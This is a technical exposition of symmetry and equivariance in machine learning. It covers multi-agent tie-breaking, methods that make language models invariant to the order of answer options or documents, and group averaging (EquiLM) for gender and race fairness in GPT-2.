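A perfectly symmetric environment can also require the agents to behave differently. Suppose two agents each choose action A or B without communicating, and the team earns 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Neither agent observes anything that distinguishes it from the other, so an equivariant policy must give both the same output. Xu and colleagues include the short proof. If xᵢ = xⱼ, swapping agents i and j leaves the input unchanged, so it must leave the output unchanged, and therefore f(x)ᵢ = f(x)ⱼ. A deterministic equivariant policy picks the same action for both agents and always earns 0. The same obstacle arises with any group whenever some transformation leaves the input unchanged.

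Randomness helps only partly, because if each agent independently picks A with probability p, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. With two separate policies, the agents can differ every time, since one can always pick A and the other always B. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that training a single shared policy cannot find an optimal solution to this game, but training two separate policies can.

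The performance lost by sharing parameters can grow quickly with the size of the team. If ten agents must take ten different jobs, their best shared random policy is to pick uniformly, which succeeds with probability 10!/10¹⁰, or about 0.04%. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example in which this loss grows exponentially with the number of agents.

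Exact ties are rare when agents have continuous positions, but near-ties are also a problem. Because the network is continuous, two agents with almost identical inputs receive almost identical scores for each action, so small errors can determine which agent takes which action.

The usual remedies all break the tie. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives every agent its own parameters and updates the agents one after another, because individual improvements made simultaneously can leave the team worse off. Slot numbers like those in *HiComm* let a shared network assign different actions to different agents. A central controller can also choose (A, B) or (B, A) for the whole team, with probability 1/2 each. That rule favours neither agent, so the probabilities are still equivariant, although individual draws are not. The learned gate described above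 would not help, because the game's rules are symmetric and the gate's two models would agree.

Breaking ties is risky when agents did not train together, because they may have learned different arbitrary conventions. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) illustrates this with two strangers who each choose one of ten levers. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9, and the players score only if they choose the same one. Partners who train together can agree on one of the nine, but strangers who choose among the nine at random match only one time in nine. If each player's policy must treat the nine equal levers alike, the best choice is the tenth, which earns both players 0.9 every time.

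## Language models that ignore the order of options or documents

In a multiple-choice prompt, word order matters within the question and within each option, but the options form a set. A model is *set-permutation invariant* if reordering the elements of such a set leaves its output unchanged, while word order inside each element still matters. The elements can also be documents from a search engine or two essays that the model has to compare.

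### Position encoding and the causal mask

Most language models are *decoder-only* transformers, which generate one token at a time. Attention by itself ignores order, so these models add a *position encoding*, which marks where each token is, and a *causal mask*, which blocks attention to later tokens. Most current models use rotary position encoding, which makes the attention between two tokens depend on the distance between them.

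Removing the position encoding alone does not make a causal language model ignore order. Suppose the first token has a 1 in some entry of its vector and every other token has a 0 there. If a layer takes a plain average over all the tokens the causal mask allows, that entry becomes 1/2 for the second token, 1/3 for the third, and 1/i for the i-th. Later layers can compute each token's position from that number.

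Egressy and Stühmer tested this on Google's Gemma 2B. They removed its position encoding, fine-tuned it on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and ran each question with its four options in all 24 orders. The model's accuracy averaged 35.70% across the orders, but it got only 14.76% of the questions right in every order. When they kept the position encoding and instead removed the causal mask from the prompt, the model averaged 57.62% and got 27.47% right in every order. Removing both made the two scores equal, but the model could then no longer tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and it scored 32.08%, when guessing would score 25%.

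### Set-LLM

To build Set-LLM, Egressy and Stühmer remove both sources of order and then restore only the order that matters. They start with the positions. If the question occupies positions 0 to 5, every option starts at position 6 and counts up from there. The text after the options starts at a position that depends only on their total length, so reordering the options doesn't change it.

Shared positions make the model set-permutation invariant, but they also make it unable to distinguish some prompts that mean different things. In Egressy and Stühmer's example, one person finds Paris great and London awful, and another finds Paris awful and London great. If each prompt lists the two opinions as a set, "Paris" and "London" have the same position, and so do "great" and "awful". Both prompts then contain the same words at the same positions, so the model must give both people the same answer.

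A mask fixes this by stopping tokens in one element of a set from attending to tokens in another. "Great" can now attend to "Paris" in the first prompt and only to "London" in the second, so its vector differs between the two. All other attention within the prompt is bidirectional, and the answer attends to the whole prompt.

The proof works through one attention layer. Let X be the matrix with one token vector per row, and let P be the permutation matrix that reorders the rows when the options change places.

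- Every token keeps its word and its position number, so the reordered prompt has the table PX.
- The attention score between two tokens depends only on their own two rows. The table of scores Z therefore becomes PZPᵀ, with the same scores in new places.
- The mask M becomes PMPᵀ. It blocks a pair of tokens only if they belong to different elements of the same set, and moving whole elements does not change that. A causal mask would fail here, because it depends on which token comes first.
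- Each token therefore normalizes the same scores as before, so the table of attention weights A becomes PAPᵀ.

If V is the layer's value matrix, the new output is

(PAPᵀ)(PX)V = PA(PᵀP)XV = P(AXV),

because PᵀP is the identity. This is the old output with its rows moved, so the layer is equivariant, and by the stacking argument so are all the layers together. The model predicts the next word from the last token of the prompt. That token comes after the options and doesn't move, so the prediction stays the same.

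The options must not be labeled with letters or numbers. If the third option is always labeled "C", moving it changes its label, and the new prompt is no longer a reordering of the old one. Egressy and Stühmer therefore removed the numbering from the one benchmark that had it.

### How accurate Set-LLM is

They tested Set-LLM with two Gemma models from Google and three Llama models from Meta, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used ARC-Challenge and three benchmarks of everyday reasoning, PIQA, CommonsenseQA and SIQA. Each question has two to five options. After fine-tuning each model separately on each benchmark, they computed two scores. The random-order score is the average accuracy over all orderings, and the adversarial score counts a question only if the model answers it correctly in every ordering. For CommonsenseQA, they used 24 of the 120 possible orderings of its five options.

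The ordinary Gemma 2B scored 55.20% on ARC-Challenge in random order and 23.72% in adversarial order. Set-LLM scored 57.76% in both, using 32-bit arithmetic to keep rounding errors from making the scores differ. Preliminary fine-tuning on about 10,000 general instructions raised Set-LLM to 65.02% but the ordinary model only to 56.32%. Set-LLM has to adjust to an unfamiliar format, and ARC-Challenge has only 1,119 training questions.

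The table gives accuracy on ARC-Challenge after this preliminary step. Majority voting runs the ordinary model on every ordering of the options and picks the most frequent answer. This also removes the dependence on order, but it takes k! runs for k options.

| Base model | Ordinary, random order | Ordinary, adversarial order | Majority vote | Set-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 56.32 | 26.88 | 60.15 | 65.02 |
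| Gemma 7B | 83.52 | 64.33 | 85.58 | 83.45 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.61 | 21.93 | 57.17 | 59.30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.16 | 53.07 | 76.37 | 75.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.04 | 64.51 | 85.32 | 84.13 |

Set-LLM beat the ordinary model in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark with adversarial order, and in 18 with random order. Both losses were with Gemma 7B, by 0.07 points on ARC-Challenge and 0.52 on CommonsenseQA. Set-LLM beat majority voting in 16 of the 20 combinations, and three of the four losses were on ARC-Challenge.

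To check whether fine-tuning on one benchmark made the model worse at others, Egressy and Stühmer tested each fine-tuned version of Gemma 2B on the three benchmarks it had not been trained on. Set-LLM outperformed both the ordinary model and majority voting in 10 of 12 cases. All of these benchmarks consist of short multiple-choice questions, so the results don't show how the design affects long documents or open-ended writing.

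### Modifying a model without retraining it

A year earlier, McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024) made nearly the same two changes to already trained models in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*. Their method, Set-Based Prompting, gives the options shared start positions and blocks attention between them, but keeps the causal mask inside each option, as in ordinary training. The guarantee of order independence holds for any transformer, and the method takes slightly less computation than usual because it skips attention between some pairs of tokens.

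Set-Based Prompting can reduce accuracy, by an amount that varies by model. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran CommonsenseQA with the options in their original order and in reverse. For every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct, accuracy with Set-Based Prompting was between the share of questions that the unmodified model got right in both orders and the share that it got right in at least one. On MMLU, they ran all 24 orderings for some of the models. Set-Based Prompting scored within or above the middle half of the 24 scores for the Llama 2 models, but as badly as the worst ordering for Llama 3. They suggest that accuracy drops because the format is outside the range of inputs that the model's fine-tuning covered.

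If so, fine-tuning on the new format should help. In *Order Independence With Finetuning*, Brown and McIlroy (2025) trained two versions of Llama 2 7B on MMLU and tested them on other benchmarks. On CommonsenseQA, the order-independent accuracy after training exceeded the share of questions that the original model had answered correctly in at least one of two orders. General language ability hardly changed. The gain depended on a loss function that rewards a margin between the right answer and the best wrong one, and the standard loss lowered accuracy. The drop is probably specific to their set-up, since Egressy and Stühmer's models improved with the standard loss.

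Blocking attention between elements has a drawback that training can only partly repair. The vectors for one option cannot reflect what the other options say, so the model can compare them only in the tokens that follow. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, keep the comparison with a method called PINE, which also needs no retraining. It allows documents to attend to each other in both directions and keeps the causal mask only inside each document. Positions then need a new rule, and PINE computes them afresh for each document that is doing the attending:

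1. It measures how strongly this document attends to each of the others, with the position encoding switched off.
2. It assigns the attending document the last place.
3. It puts the other documents in front, with the most relevant one nearest.

None of these steps uses the order of the documents in the prompt, so the output of this layer and every later layer can't depend on it. The proof assumes the relevance scores are all different. To break a tie, the program would need a rule that doesn't depend on the order of the documents in the prompt.

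Wang and colleagues tested PINE on RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two responses. When the responses to the reasoning questions were shuffled, Llama 3 70B scored 87.6% with PINE and 78.9% without it. The unmodified model scored 87.8% when the better response always came first and 80.3% when it always came second. Its shuffled score should be near the average of those two, about 84%, so it is odd that 78.9% is below both. Measured against that average, PINE's gain is about 3.5 points for this model and almost nothing for the 8B version.

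PINE clearly outperformed Parallel Context Windows, an older masking method that blocks attention between documents and gives them shared positions, scoring 73.4% against 56.5% on the same questions with the 8B model. In finding an answer in a list of documents, PINE scored 1.2 points above the unmodified 70B model's average with ten documents and 2.0 points below it with twenty. Its unoptimized code took about twice as long as ordinary inference for pairs of responses and eight times as long for twenty documents.

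### Order sensitivity in recent models

Larger models are less sensitive to order. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on about a thousand questions from the American law school admission exam. Shuffling the options changed the accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 0.1 points. It changed between 0.5% and 6.2% of the answers given by the leading models of 2025, and 25–30% of those given by small models. The paper attributes these changes to chance because about as many answers became right as became wrong, but effects of order that differ from question to question would also cancel out.

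*Position bias* is a general preference for a certain place in the list, while *order sensitivity* is any change of answer when the order changes. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found hardly any position bias in models that compare pairs of responses, yet some of the models often reversed their verdicts when the order changed. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models as judges in legal disputes. Reversing the order of the parties revealed a significant bias in eight models, three towards the first party and five towards the second. It also changed individual verdicts by more than the bias could explain.

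Judges' verdicts also agreed less often with the reference answer when they depended on the order of the responses. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judge models agreed with the reference on 60–69% of the pairs where swapping the responses did not change the verdict, but on only 47–51% of the pairs where it did. The measured flip rate depends on how the verdict is read. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied 924 pairs for which the judge did not begin its reply with a verdict. The flip rate was 89.7% when they read a verdict from the probabilities of the first token, and 47.5% when they let the judge finish its reply.

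A *decision model* takes a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option in a single pass, without generating a reply. Such models are useful for routing documents or choosing an agent's next tool. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) tests ten of them, including OpenAI's Decisions API, and compares their average accuracy with their worst-case accuracy, which counts a question only if the model gets it right in every order tested. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, worst-case accuracy was between 13.5% and 64.2% lower than average accuracy, depending on the model.

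The loss grows with the number of options. On a task that sorts customer requests by intent, the Decisions API lost 2.2% of its accuracy with four options and 55.8% with 151. Part of that growth comes from the measure, because Liu and colleagues tested as many orders as there were options, which gave questions with more options more chances to fail. Errors also add up over a sequence of decisions. The most robust model, Mammoth 27B, kept 88.8% of its average success after one step of a web-browsing task and 53.8% after five.

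### Decision models with the symmetry built in

Liu and colleagues then trained a decision model with 1.7 billion parameters and used it to compare remedies. The one they recommend, *tree attention*, is the combination of mask and shared positions from Set-Based Prompting. These are some of the results, averaged over seven benchmarks:

| Remedy | Average accuracy (%) | Points lost in the worst case |
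|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9 | 10.4 |
| Correcting for favoured positions | 67.9 | 12.5 |
| Training on newly shuffled options | 68.6 | 9.8 |
| Encoding question and options separately | 60.5 | 0.0 |
| Tree attention, no retraining | 66.8 | 0.0 |
| Tree attention, trained | 67.9 | 0.0 |

The correction estimates which positions in the list the model tends to choose and adjusts every answer accordingly. It failed, which suggests that the sensitivity comes mostly from individual questions and not from a general bias. Encoding the question and each option separately is also invariant, but the options then cannot attend to the question. This is especially harmful for questions that ask which option is *not* true, where accuracy fell from 68.0% to 44.4%. Tree attention lets each option attend to the question. It took about as long as the ordinary model on short questions, but on long documents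 its median delay was 598 milliseconds, compared with 413 for the ordinary model.

A model guaranteed to ignore order can still be less accurate on average than one without the guarantee. A tree-attention model with 4 billion parameters scored 74.3% in every order, while the slightly larger d3-mini averaged 78.9%. The worst-case accuracy of d3-mini was 72.7%, which was not statistically significantly different from the tree-attention model's 74.3%.

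*Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention* (Amit, 2026) tested the two changes separately and together on a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model. Across five reorderings of each question, the unmodified model changed its answer 8.30% of the time. Blocking attention between options reduced this to 3.82%, while sharing the start positions alone increased it to 12.16%. Both changes together reduced it to 0.11%.

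The second result seems to contradict *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), which argues that shared positions alone make the answer independent of the order of the options within one question, because attention sums over tokens without regard to their order. The claim holds if options can attend to each other in both directions. Under a causal mask, a later option can attend to an earlier one but not the reverse, so the answer can still depend on the order.

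If the symmetry were exact, no answers should change, and Amit does not explain the remaining 0.11%. Rounding is one possible cause. Another is the numbering of options in the paper's example prompt, which would reveal their order if the numbers stay in place when the options move. *DeciForm* (2026) lists further conditions for an exact guarantee. The restriction on attention must hold in every layer, and if two options tie for the highest score, the program must break the tie by their content, not their position in the list.

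### What an ordinary decoder cannot learn

All these designs alter the attention layers or the positions, which raises the question of whether an ordinary decoder could learn the same property. One way would be to rearrange the options internally into a standard order before answering. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (Alur, Hays and colleagues, 2025) studies an easier version of this task, in which the model receives a shuffled list and a description of the shuffle and must restore the original order.

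A decoder built only from attention layers provably cannot restore a shuffled list to its original order, whatever its weights or number of layers, even when the input describes the shuffle. Suppose the list A, B arrives as B, A. The input has four rows: two that describe the shuffle, then B, then A. To write out the original list, the model must put A in some row and B in the row below, so A can be no lower than row 3. But A enters in row 4, and the causal mask prevents information from moving up from row 4 to row 3. Any shuffle that changes the order moves at least one item to a later row, so the same problem always arises.

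The theorem leaves out the feed-forward layers of real transformers, but these could not help restore the list because they process each token separately. The theorem does depend on the assumption that the restored list must fit into the rows of the input. Alur and colleagues prove that two attention layers are enough if the input ends with as many blank tokens as there are items, or if there is no causal mask. In an experiment with ten items, a two-layer model with the mask did no better than guessing, but without the mask it restored the lists almost perfectly.

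The theorem therefore doesn't prove that an ordinary decoder must be sensitive to the order of its options. Sorting the options is only one way to ignore their order. The last token can attend to every option, so it could compute a sum or a maximum over them instead. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers also creates extra rows to work in. However, even if training produced suitable weights, current verifiers could not prove that a full-size language model ignores the order.

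### Training against the worst order

Training can still reduce the problem. *PEARL* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) deals with *demonstrations*, the worked examples in a prompt that show the model what to do. Adding demonstrations raised Llama 3 8B's average score but could lower its score in the worst order. An attacker who tried every order could cut the score by at least half for more than 50% of the prompts on one task and more than 80% on another.

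PEARL trains the language model together with a second, smaller network that searches for orders of the prompt's examples that hurt the language model's performance. For each training prompt, the small network estimates how much harder the task would become if any two examples changed places. It turns these estimates into probabilities for placing each example in each position and draws an ordering from them. Training updates the small network to raise the language model's error and the language model to lower it. Chen and colleagues discard the small network after training, so the language model runs at its normal speed.

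The tests of PEARL covered four tasks that the model had not trained on, and scored how closely each output matched a reference answer from 0 to 100. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, PEARL raised Llama 3 8B's average score from 57.3 to 62.9 and its worst-order score from 49.4 to 56.4 when the prompt had two examples. With four examples, the average rose from 59.7 to 63.1 and the worst-order score from 30.6 to 39.6. Shuffling the examples during training raised the four-example worst-order score only to 31.8.

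PEARL makes bad orders less harmful, but its design does not guarantee the same answer for every order. With four examples, the trained model's score in the worst order was still more than a third below its average.

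## Averaging a language model over word swaps

Set-LLM and tree attention give a language model a symmetry by changing its attention layers. Group averaging doesn't change the layers, so it also works on pretrained models. Basu and colleagues call this *equi-tuning*. They tried it on a toy command language and then on GPT-2, where they aimed to make the model write about men and women, or about Black and White people, in the same way.

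The toy language is SCAN, a set of simple English commands that a network must translate into actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. In the Add Jump test, the training data contain "jump" only as a command on its own, but they contain many longer commands with other verbs, such as "run twice". The test commands combine "jump" with other words, as in "turn left after jump twice". Basu and colleagues trained an LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory. It translated 99.1% of the validation commands correctly and 0.0% of the test commands.

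A symmetry can supply what the LSTM failed to learn. Let g swap "jump" and "run" in the command, and JUMP and RUN in the translation. If f is equivariant and translates "run twice" correctly, then

f("jump twice") = f(g "run twice") = g f("run twice") = g(RUN RUN) = JUMP JUMP.

Gordon, Lopez-Paz and colleagues built networks with this property and trained them from scratch in *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language*. Equi-tuning instead starts from the trained LSTM that failed the test.

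### The nearest equivariant model

Let M be the trained network, and let F be the equivariant model we are looking for. Basu and colleagues want F to stay as close to M as possible, so they add up the squared distances between the two models' outputs over all the transformed copies of an input x:

minimize Σ ‖M(gx) − F(gx)‖², summing over every g in G, subject to F(gx) = g F(x).

The constraint lets us write gF(x) in place of F(gx). We can then apply g⁻¹ to both outputs, because a word swap only reorders the entries of a list, and reordering two lists in the same way doesn't change the distance between them. Each term becomes

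‖M(gx) − g F(x)‖² = ‖g⁻¹M(gx) − F(x)‖².

Now there are |G| fixed points, p(g) = g⁻¹M(gx), and a single point F(x) that we can choose. If m is the mean of the fixed points, then for any choice y,

Σ ‖p(g) − y‖² = Σ ‖p(g) − m‖² + |G| · ‖m − y‖².

The cross terms vanish because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Only the last term depends on y, and it is smallest when y = m. The solution is therefore

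F(x) = (1/|G|) · Σ g⁻¹M(gx).

We chose F(x) separately at each input, but the choices at x and hx are consistent because F is the group average, which we already know is equivariant.

The formula uses only M's outputs M(gx), so we only need rules for how g changes a command and how it changes a translation. A network with symmetric layers also needs a rule for how g changes each hidden layer, and there is no obvious way to swap "jump" and "run" among the 64 numbers in the LSTM's memory.

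### Results on SCAN

Basu and colleagues trained ordinary networks for 200,000 steps, applied the average, and fine-tuned the averaged networks for another 10,000 steps. Besides the LSTM, they used two other recurrent networks, the GRU and the simpler RNN. In a second test, Around Right, the training data contain "around left" but never "around right", and g swaps the two directions. The table gives the percentage of test commands each network translated correctly, averaged over three runs.

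| Test | Network | Ordinary | Equivariant, trained from scratch | Equi-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add Jump | LSTM | 0.0 | 98.3 | 97.9 |
| Add Jump | GRU | 0.0 | 99.8 | 81.1 |
| Add Jump | RNN | 0.2 | 87.4 | 83.9 |
| Around Right | LSTM | 0.4 | 89.6 | 95.7 |
| Around Right | GRU | 0.1 | 82.7 | 91.6 |
| Around Right | RNN | 5.9 | 84.5 | 78.4 |

The equi-tuned LSTM did about as well on Add Jump as the network trained from scratch, and better on Around Right. The fine-tuning was essential. When Basu, Katdare and colleagues (2023) applied the average to the LSTM without fine-tuning, in *Efficient Equivariant Transfer Learning from Pretrained Models*, it translated only 7.1% of the Add Jump test commands, and its accuracy on the validation commands fell from 99.1% to 62.5%.

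The drop follows from the formula, because the averaged prediction for "run twice" is half the LSTM's own prediction, which is good, and half its swapped prediction for "jump twice", which is bad. Equivariance guarantees that the averaged network does equally badly on both commands. Fine-tuning repairs this because every training command that contains "run" now also passes through the LSTM with "jump" in its place, so the LSTM is trained on "jump" in long commands.

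The equivariant model nearest to M can be a poor one because the average gives wrong copies the same weight as right ones. The 2023 paper therefore also proposes weighted averages and a method, equizero, that keeps only one copy.

The SCAN results show that the construction works, but not that a network can discover symmetries. The test is meant to probe whether a network learns that "jump" and "run" behave alike, but whoever wrote down g already knew this and supplied it.

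### Fairness as a symmetry of words

The same machinery can swap "man" and "woman". Basu and colleagues sort the vocabulary into types of words:

- *Equality words* come in lists with one entry for each demographic group, such as [man, woman] and [king, queen].
- *Neutral words*, such as "doctor" and "chess", stay the same under every swap.
- *General words* are those that the user can't or doesn't want to put in either of the other types. Only a relaxed version of the method uses them.

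If there are d demographic groups, every list has d entries. The transformation g replaces each equality word with the next one in its list, and the last word with the first. Repeating g gives a cyclic group of d transformations. With two demographic groups, g swaps the two words in each list. It acts on a sentence word by word, so it turns "he is playing chess" into "she is playing chess".

Let X₁ be a prompt and X₂ a continuation. Basu and colleagues call a language model fair if

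P(gX₂ | gX₁) = P(X₂ | X₁) for every g in the group and every X₁ and X₂.

The model must then be as likely to continue "he is a" with "dad" as it is to continue "she is a" with "mom". The probability of a neutral continuation cannot depend on the group in the prompt, so "nurse" is equally likely after "the man worked as a" and "the woman worked as a". After a neutral prompt such as "the doctor said that", "he" and "she" must have exactly the same probability. This applies to every neutral prompt, including those about matters where the groups really differ.

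An older definition, by Yeo and Chen, required similar prompts about different groups to produce similar sentences, so someone has to decide what counts as similar. Similarity is hard to measure for long answers. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) does it by breaking answers into individual claims, comparing the claims, and testing whether answers vary more between groups than within them. The equation doesn't require a similarity measure. If it holds, each possible answer to one prompt has a counterpart for the other that is identical apart from the swapped words and has the same probability.

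### From one word to a whole continuation

Basu and colleagues apply the average to a language model M and call the result EquiLM. At each step, M returns a list with the probability of every word in the vocabulary. EquiLM instead returns the group average of M, written φ(X) for a text X.

When g acts on a list of probabilities p, each probability travels with its word, so the entry for gw in the new list is the entry for w in the old one, or (gp)[gw] = p[w]. Since φ is equivariant,

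φ(gX)[gw] = (g φ(X))[gw] = φ(X)[w].

This is the fairness equation for a single word. A language model writes one word at a time, so the probability of a continuation X₂ = w₁w₂…wₖ is a product with one factor for each word. After the swap, the product is

P(gX₂ | gX₁) = Π φ(gX₁ gw₁ … gwᵢ₋₁)[gwᵢ], multiplying over i = 1, …, k

= Π φ(g(X₁w₁…wᵢ₋₁))[gwᵢ]

= Π φ(X₁w₁…wᵢ₋₁)[wᵢ] = P(X₂ | X₁).

The second line holds because g acts on each word separately, so transforming a text piece by piece gives the same result as transforming it whole. The third applies the single-word equation to every factor. The proof assumes that the program recomputes the average at every step and that each equality word is a single entry in the model's vocabulary, which is often untrue of real models.

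Exact equality at each word matters because small differences multiply. If the probabilities of corresponding words differed by 1% at every step, always in the same direction, the probabilities of the two continuations would differ by a factor of about 7 after 200 words.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender. One of their methods penalized any difference between the next-word probabilities after the two prompts. The resulting model did well on multiple-choice and yes/no tests, but its longer answers to the two prompts began alike and then diverged. Demir and colleagues also consider this penalty too strict, since it applies even when the model writes "she" in one answer and "he" in the other. EquiLM avoids that problem because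 g swaps words in the output as well as in the prompt.

### A vocabulary of four words

Basu and colleagues illustrate the method with a vocabulary of only four words, A, B, C and D, in which A and C form an equality list and B is neutral. Suppose for now that D is neutral too, and that M looks only at the last word of the text. The probabilities here are invented:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
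| M after "A" | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| M after "C" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| M after "C", with the entries for A and C swapped | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| EquiLM after "A" | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| EquiLM after "C" | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

To get EquiLM's output after "A", we run M on "A" and on its swapped copy "C", swap the entries for A and C in the second output, and average the two outputs. The last two rows contain the same numbers with A and C exchanged, so A is as likely after "A" as C is after "C". Each neutral word, B or D, has the same probability after "A" as after "C".

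We can check a longer continuation in the same way. After the prompt "A", the continuation "C B" has probability 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03. Swapping A and C gives the continuation "A B" after the prompt "C", which also has probability 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03.

### "His", "him" and "her"

Unlike A and C, English gendered words don't always pair one to one. "His keys" becomes "her keys" and "I saw him" becomes "I saw her", so "his" and "him" both turn into "her". If g made these swaps, no word swap could undo it, because "her" would have to go back to "his" in one sentence and to "him" in the other. Without an inverse, g can't belong to a group, so the averaging proof fails.

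Basu and colleagues left these words off their lists, which makes the swap one-to-one again. In EquiLM, however, every word that is not on a list counts as neutral. The swap therefore turns "the man lost his keys" into "the woman lost his keys", and the guarantee becomes

P("lost his keys" | "the man") = P("lost his keys" | "the woman").

This is true of EquiLM, but it is hardly what anyone means by fairness. Suppose M gives "his" a probability of 0.60 and "her" 0.04 after "the man lost", and the reverse after "the woman lost". EquiLM then gives both pronouns 0.32 after both prompts. The original model already treated the two prompts symmetrically, and averaging removed its ability to match the pronoun to the noun.

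The problem is easier to solve in a finished text. Demir and colleagues use fixed rules to swap the demographic words in a complete response and adjust the grammar to match, so "her" in "her keys" can be replaced with "his" based on the noun that follows. EquiLM has to swap probabilities before the next word exists, when "her" is a single entry for both the possessive and the object pronoun.

The relaxed version, R-EquiLM, treats the difficult words as general. For gender, Basu and colleagues put only "man" and "woman" on a list and made "he", "she", "his", "her" and "him" general. All other words were neutral, even "king" and "mother". R-EquiLM leaves general words in the prompt unchanged and takes their output probabilities from M's run on the original prompt, without averaging.

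If D is a general word in the four-word example, R-EquiLM keeps 0.35, 0.20 and 0.15 for A, B and C after the prompt "A", and takes 0.20 for D from the first row of the table. After "C", it takes 0.40 for D. The probability of a sentence containing D therefore includes a factor that differs between the two prompts, and no other factor offsets the difference. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that R-EquiLM guarantees nothing about whole sentences, and claim equal probabilities only for individual equality and neutral words.

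Even this claim needs a qualification, because the four numbers after "A" add up to 0.90 and those after "C" add up to 1.10. A program has to rescale them to add up to 1 before drawing a word, which gives A a probability of 0.39 after "A" but C only 0.32 after "C". No other rescaling would avoid this as long as D remains likelier after one prompt than after the other, because the remaining words then have less probability to share after that prompt. Rescaling does preserve the ratios between words that are not general, so A is still 1.75 times as likely as B after "A", and C is still 1.75 times as likely as B after "C".

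### The experiment with GPT-2

Basu and colleagues applied both versions to the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) without fine-tuning. They compared men with women, Black with White people, and gay with straight people. They used ten prompts from earlier work by Sheng and colleagues, five about respect, such as "The woman was known for", and five about occupation, such as "The woman worked as". Each model generated 100 continuations of up to 15 tokens for each prompt and group, for a total of 500 samples per group and task. A classifier, also by Sheng and colleagues, labeled the *regard* each sample expressed towards the person as positive, neutral, negative or other. Its labels match human judgments about 80% of the time.

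The original GPT-2 showed clear differences in regard between the groups, and both averaged versions reduced them. However, Basu, Katdare and colleagues found that if GPT-2 wrote negatively about one group, averaging spread the negativity over both. The fairness equation only requires the model to treat the two groups the same, so a model that is equally negative about both satisfies it.

EquiLM's scores for the two groups were close but not identical, even though its samples should match exactly. Basu and colleagues read the samples and traced the difference to the classifier. With the same random seed, EquiLM had written the same sentences about the gay man and the straight man except for the swapped word. The classifier gave the two sentences different labels in three of the five pairs they print. For example, it labeled "Being a great champion of good morals" positive for the straight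 man and "other" for the gay man. Exact symmetry is useful here because any remaining difference must come from the measuring instrument.

One check on whether averaging damages the model's general ability is *perplexity* on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. It rose from 23.85 to 24.82 when EquiLM swapped gender words, and was 23.85 for race and 23.86 for sexual orientation. R-EquiLM scored 23.86 for gender. On the larger WikiText-103, gender swaps raised EquiLM's perplexity from 28.26 to 29.59, and no other version exceeded 28.27.

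Basu and colleagues blame the rise on the difficulty of sorting gendered words into types, and the pronoun example suggests how this could cause it. The tiny changes in the other cases are less reassuring than they seem. For race, the only list was [Black, White]. In a passage that contains neither word, the swapped prompt is identical to the original, so averaging only evens out the probabilities of "Black" and "White" themselves. Most of Wikipedia consists of such passages, so averaging could hardly raise the perplexity.

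### Newer models

GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and nobody appears to have published a test of EquiLM on a newer one. *Efficient Model-Agnostic Multi-Group Equivariant Networks* (2023) extends the fairness definition to several attributes at once, but it also uses GPT-2.

The nearest evidence comes from *Test-Time Symmetrization* (Tahmasebi and Weber, 2026), which combined each model's answers to rewritten versions of the same question. It tested four open models with up to 14 billion parameters, without changing their weights. The tasks were graph problems, logical deduction and multiple-choice questions, and the rewrites included renumbering a graph's nodes and reordering the answer options. Wherever a model's answer depended on how the question was written, combining answers this way was substantially more accurate than asking the original question the same number of times.

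Averaging can therefore help a modern model without fine-tuning, which was not true of the LSTM on SCAN. The modern models probably answered most rewritings reasonably well, while the LSTM had failed completely on one of its two copies. But the experiments used questions with right answers and didn't involve people, so they don't show how a large model would write if a program mixed its predictions for "he" and "she" at every word of a long answer.

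EquiLM would also be hard to apply to many commercial models. It needs the probability of every word in the vocabulary at each step, and companies that sell access to a model usually reveal few or none of these probabilities.

### What the word lists leave out

The guarantee covers only words that someone has put on a list. If a prompt describes a job applicant named Mary and contains no gendered words, the swap leaves it unchanged, so EquiLM's proof does not rule out the model rating Mary lower than an otherwise identical applicant named John. The fairness equation also treats such a prompt as neutral. If "he" and "she" are on a list, they must therefore be equally likely after "Mary said that", even though favoring "she" there would be harmless.

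The user could also add names to the lists, but each name would need exactly one partner, and there is no natural way to choose it. Pairing Mary with John would balance those two names but would not guarantee that the model treats Mary and Peter alike. Leaving names off the lists can also distort the average. The prompt "Mary said she was tired" would be swapped to "Mary said he was tired", and the model's predictions after this odd sentence would make up half of the average.

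Listed words can also have other meanings. Swapping "Black" and "White" turns "the White House" into "the Black House", and swapping "straight" and "gay" turns "go straight home" into "go gay home". To predict the word after "the White", EquiLM averages the original model's probabilities after "the White" and after "the Black", so "House" probably gets about half the probability that the original model gave it.

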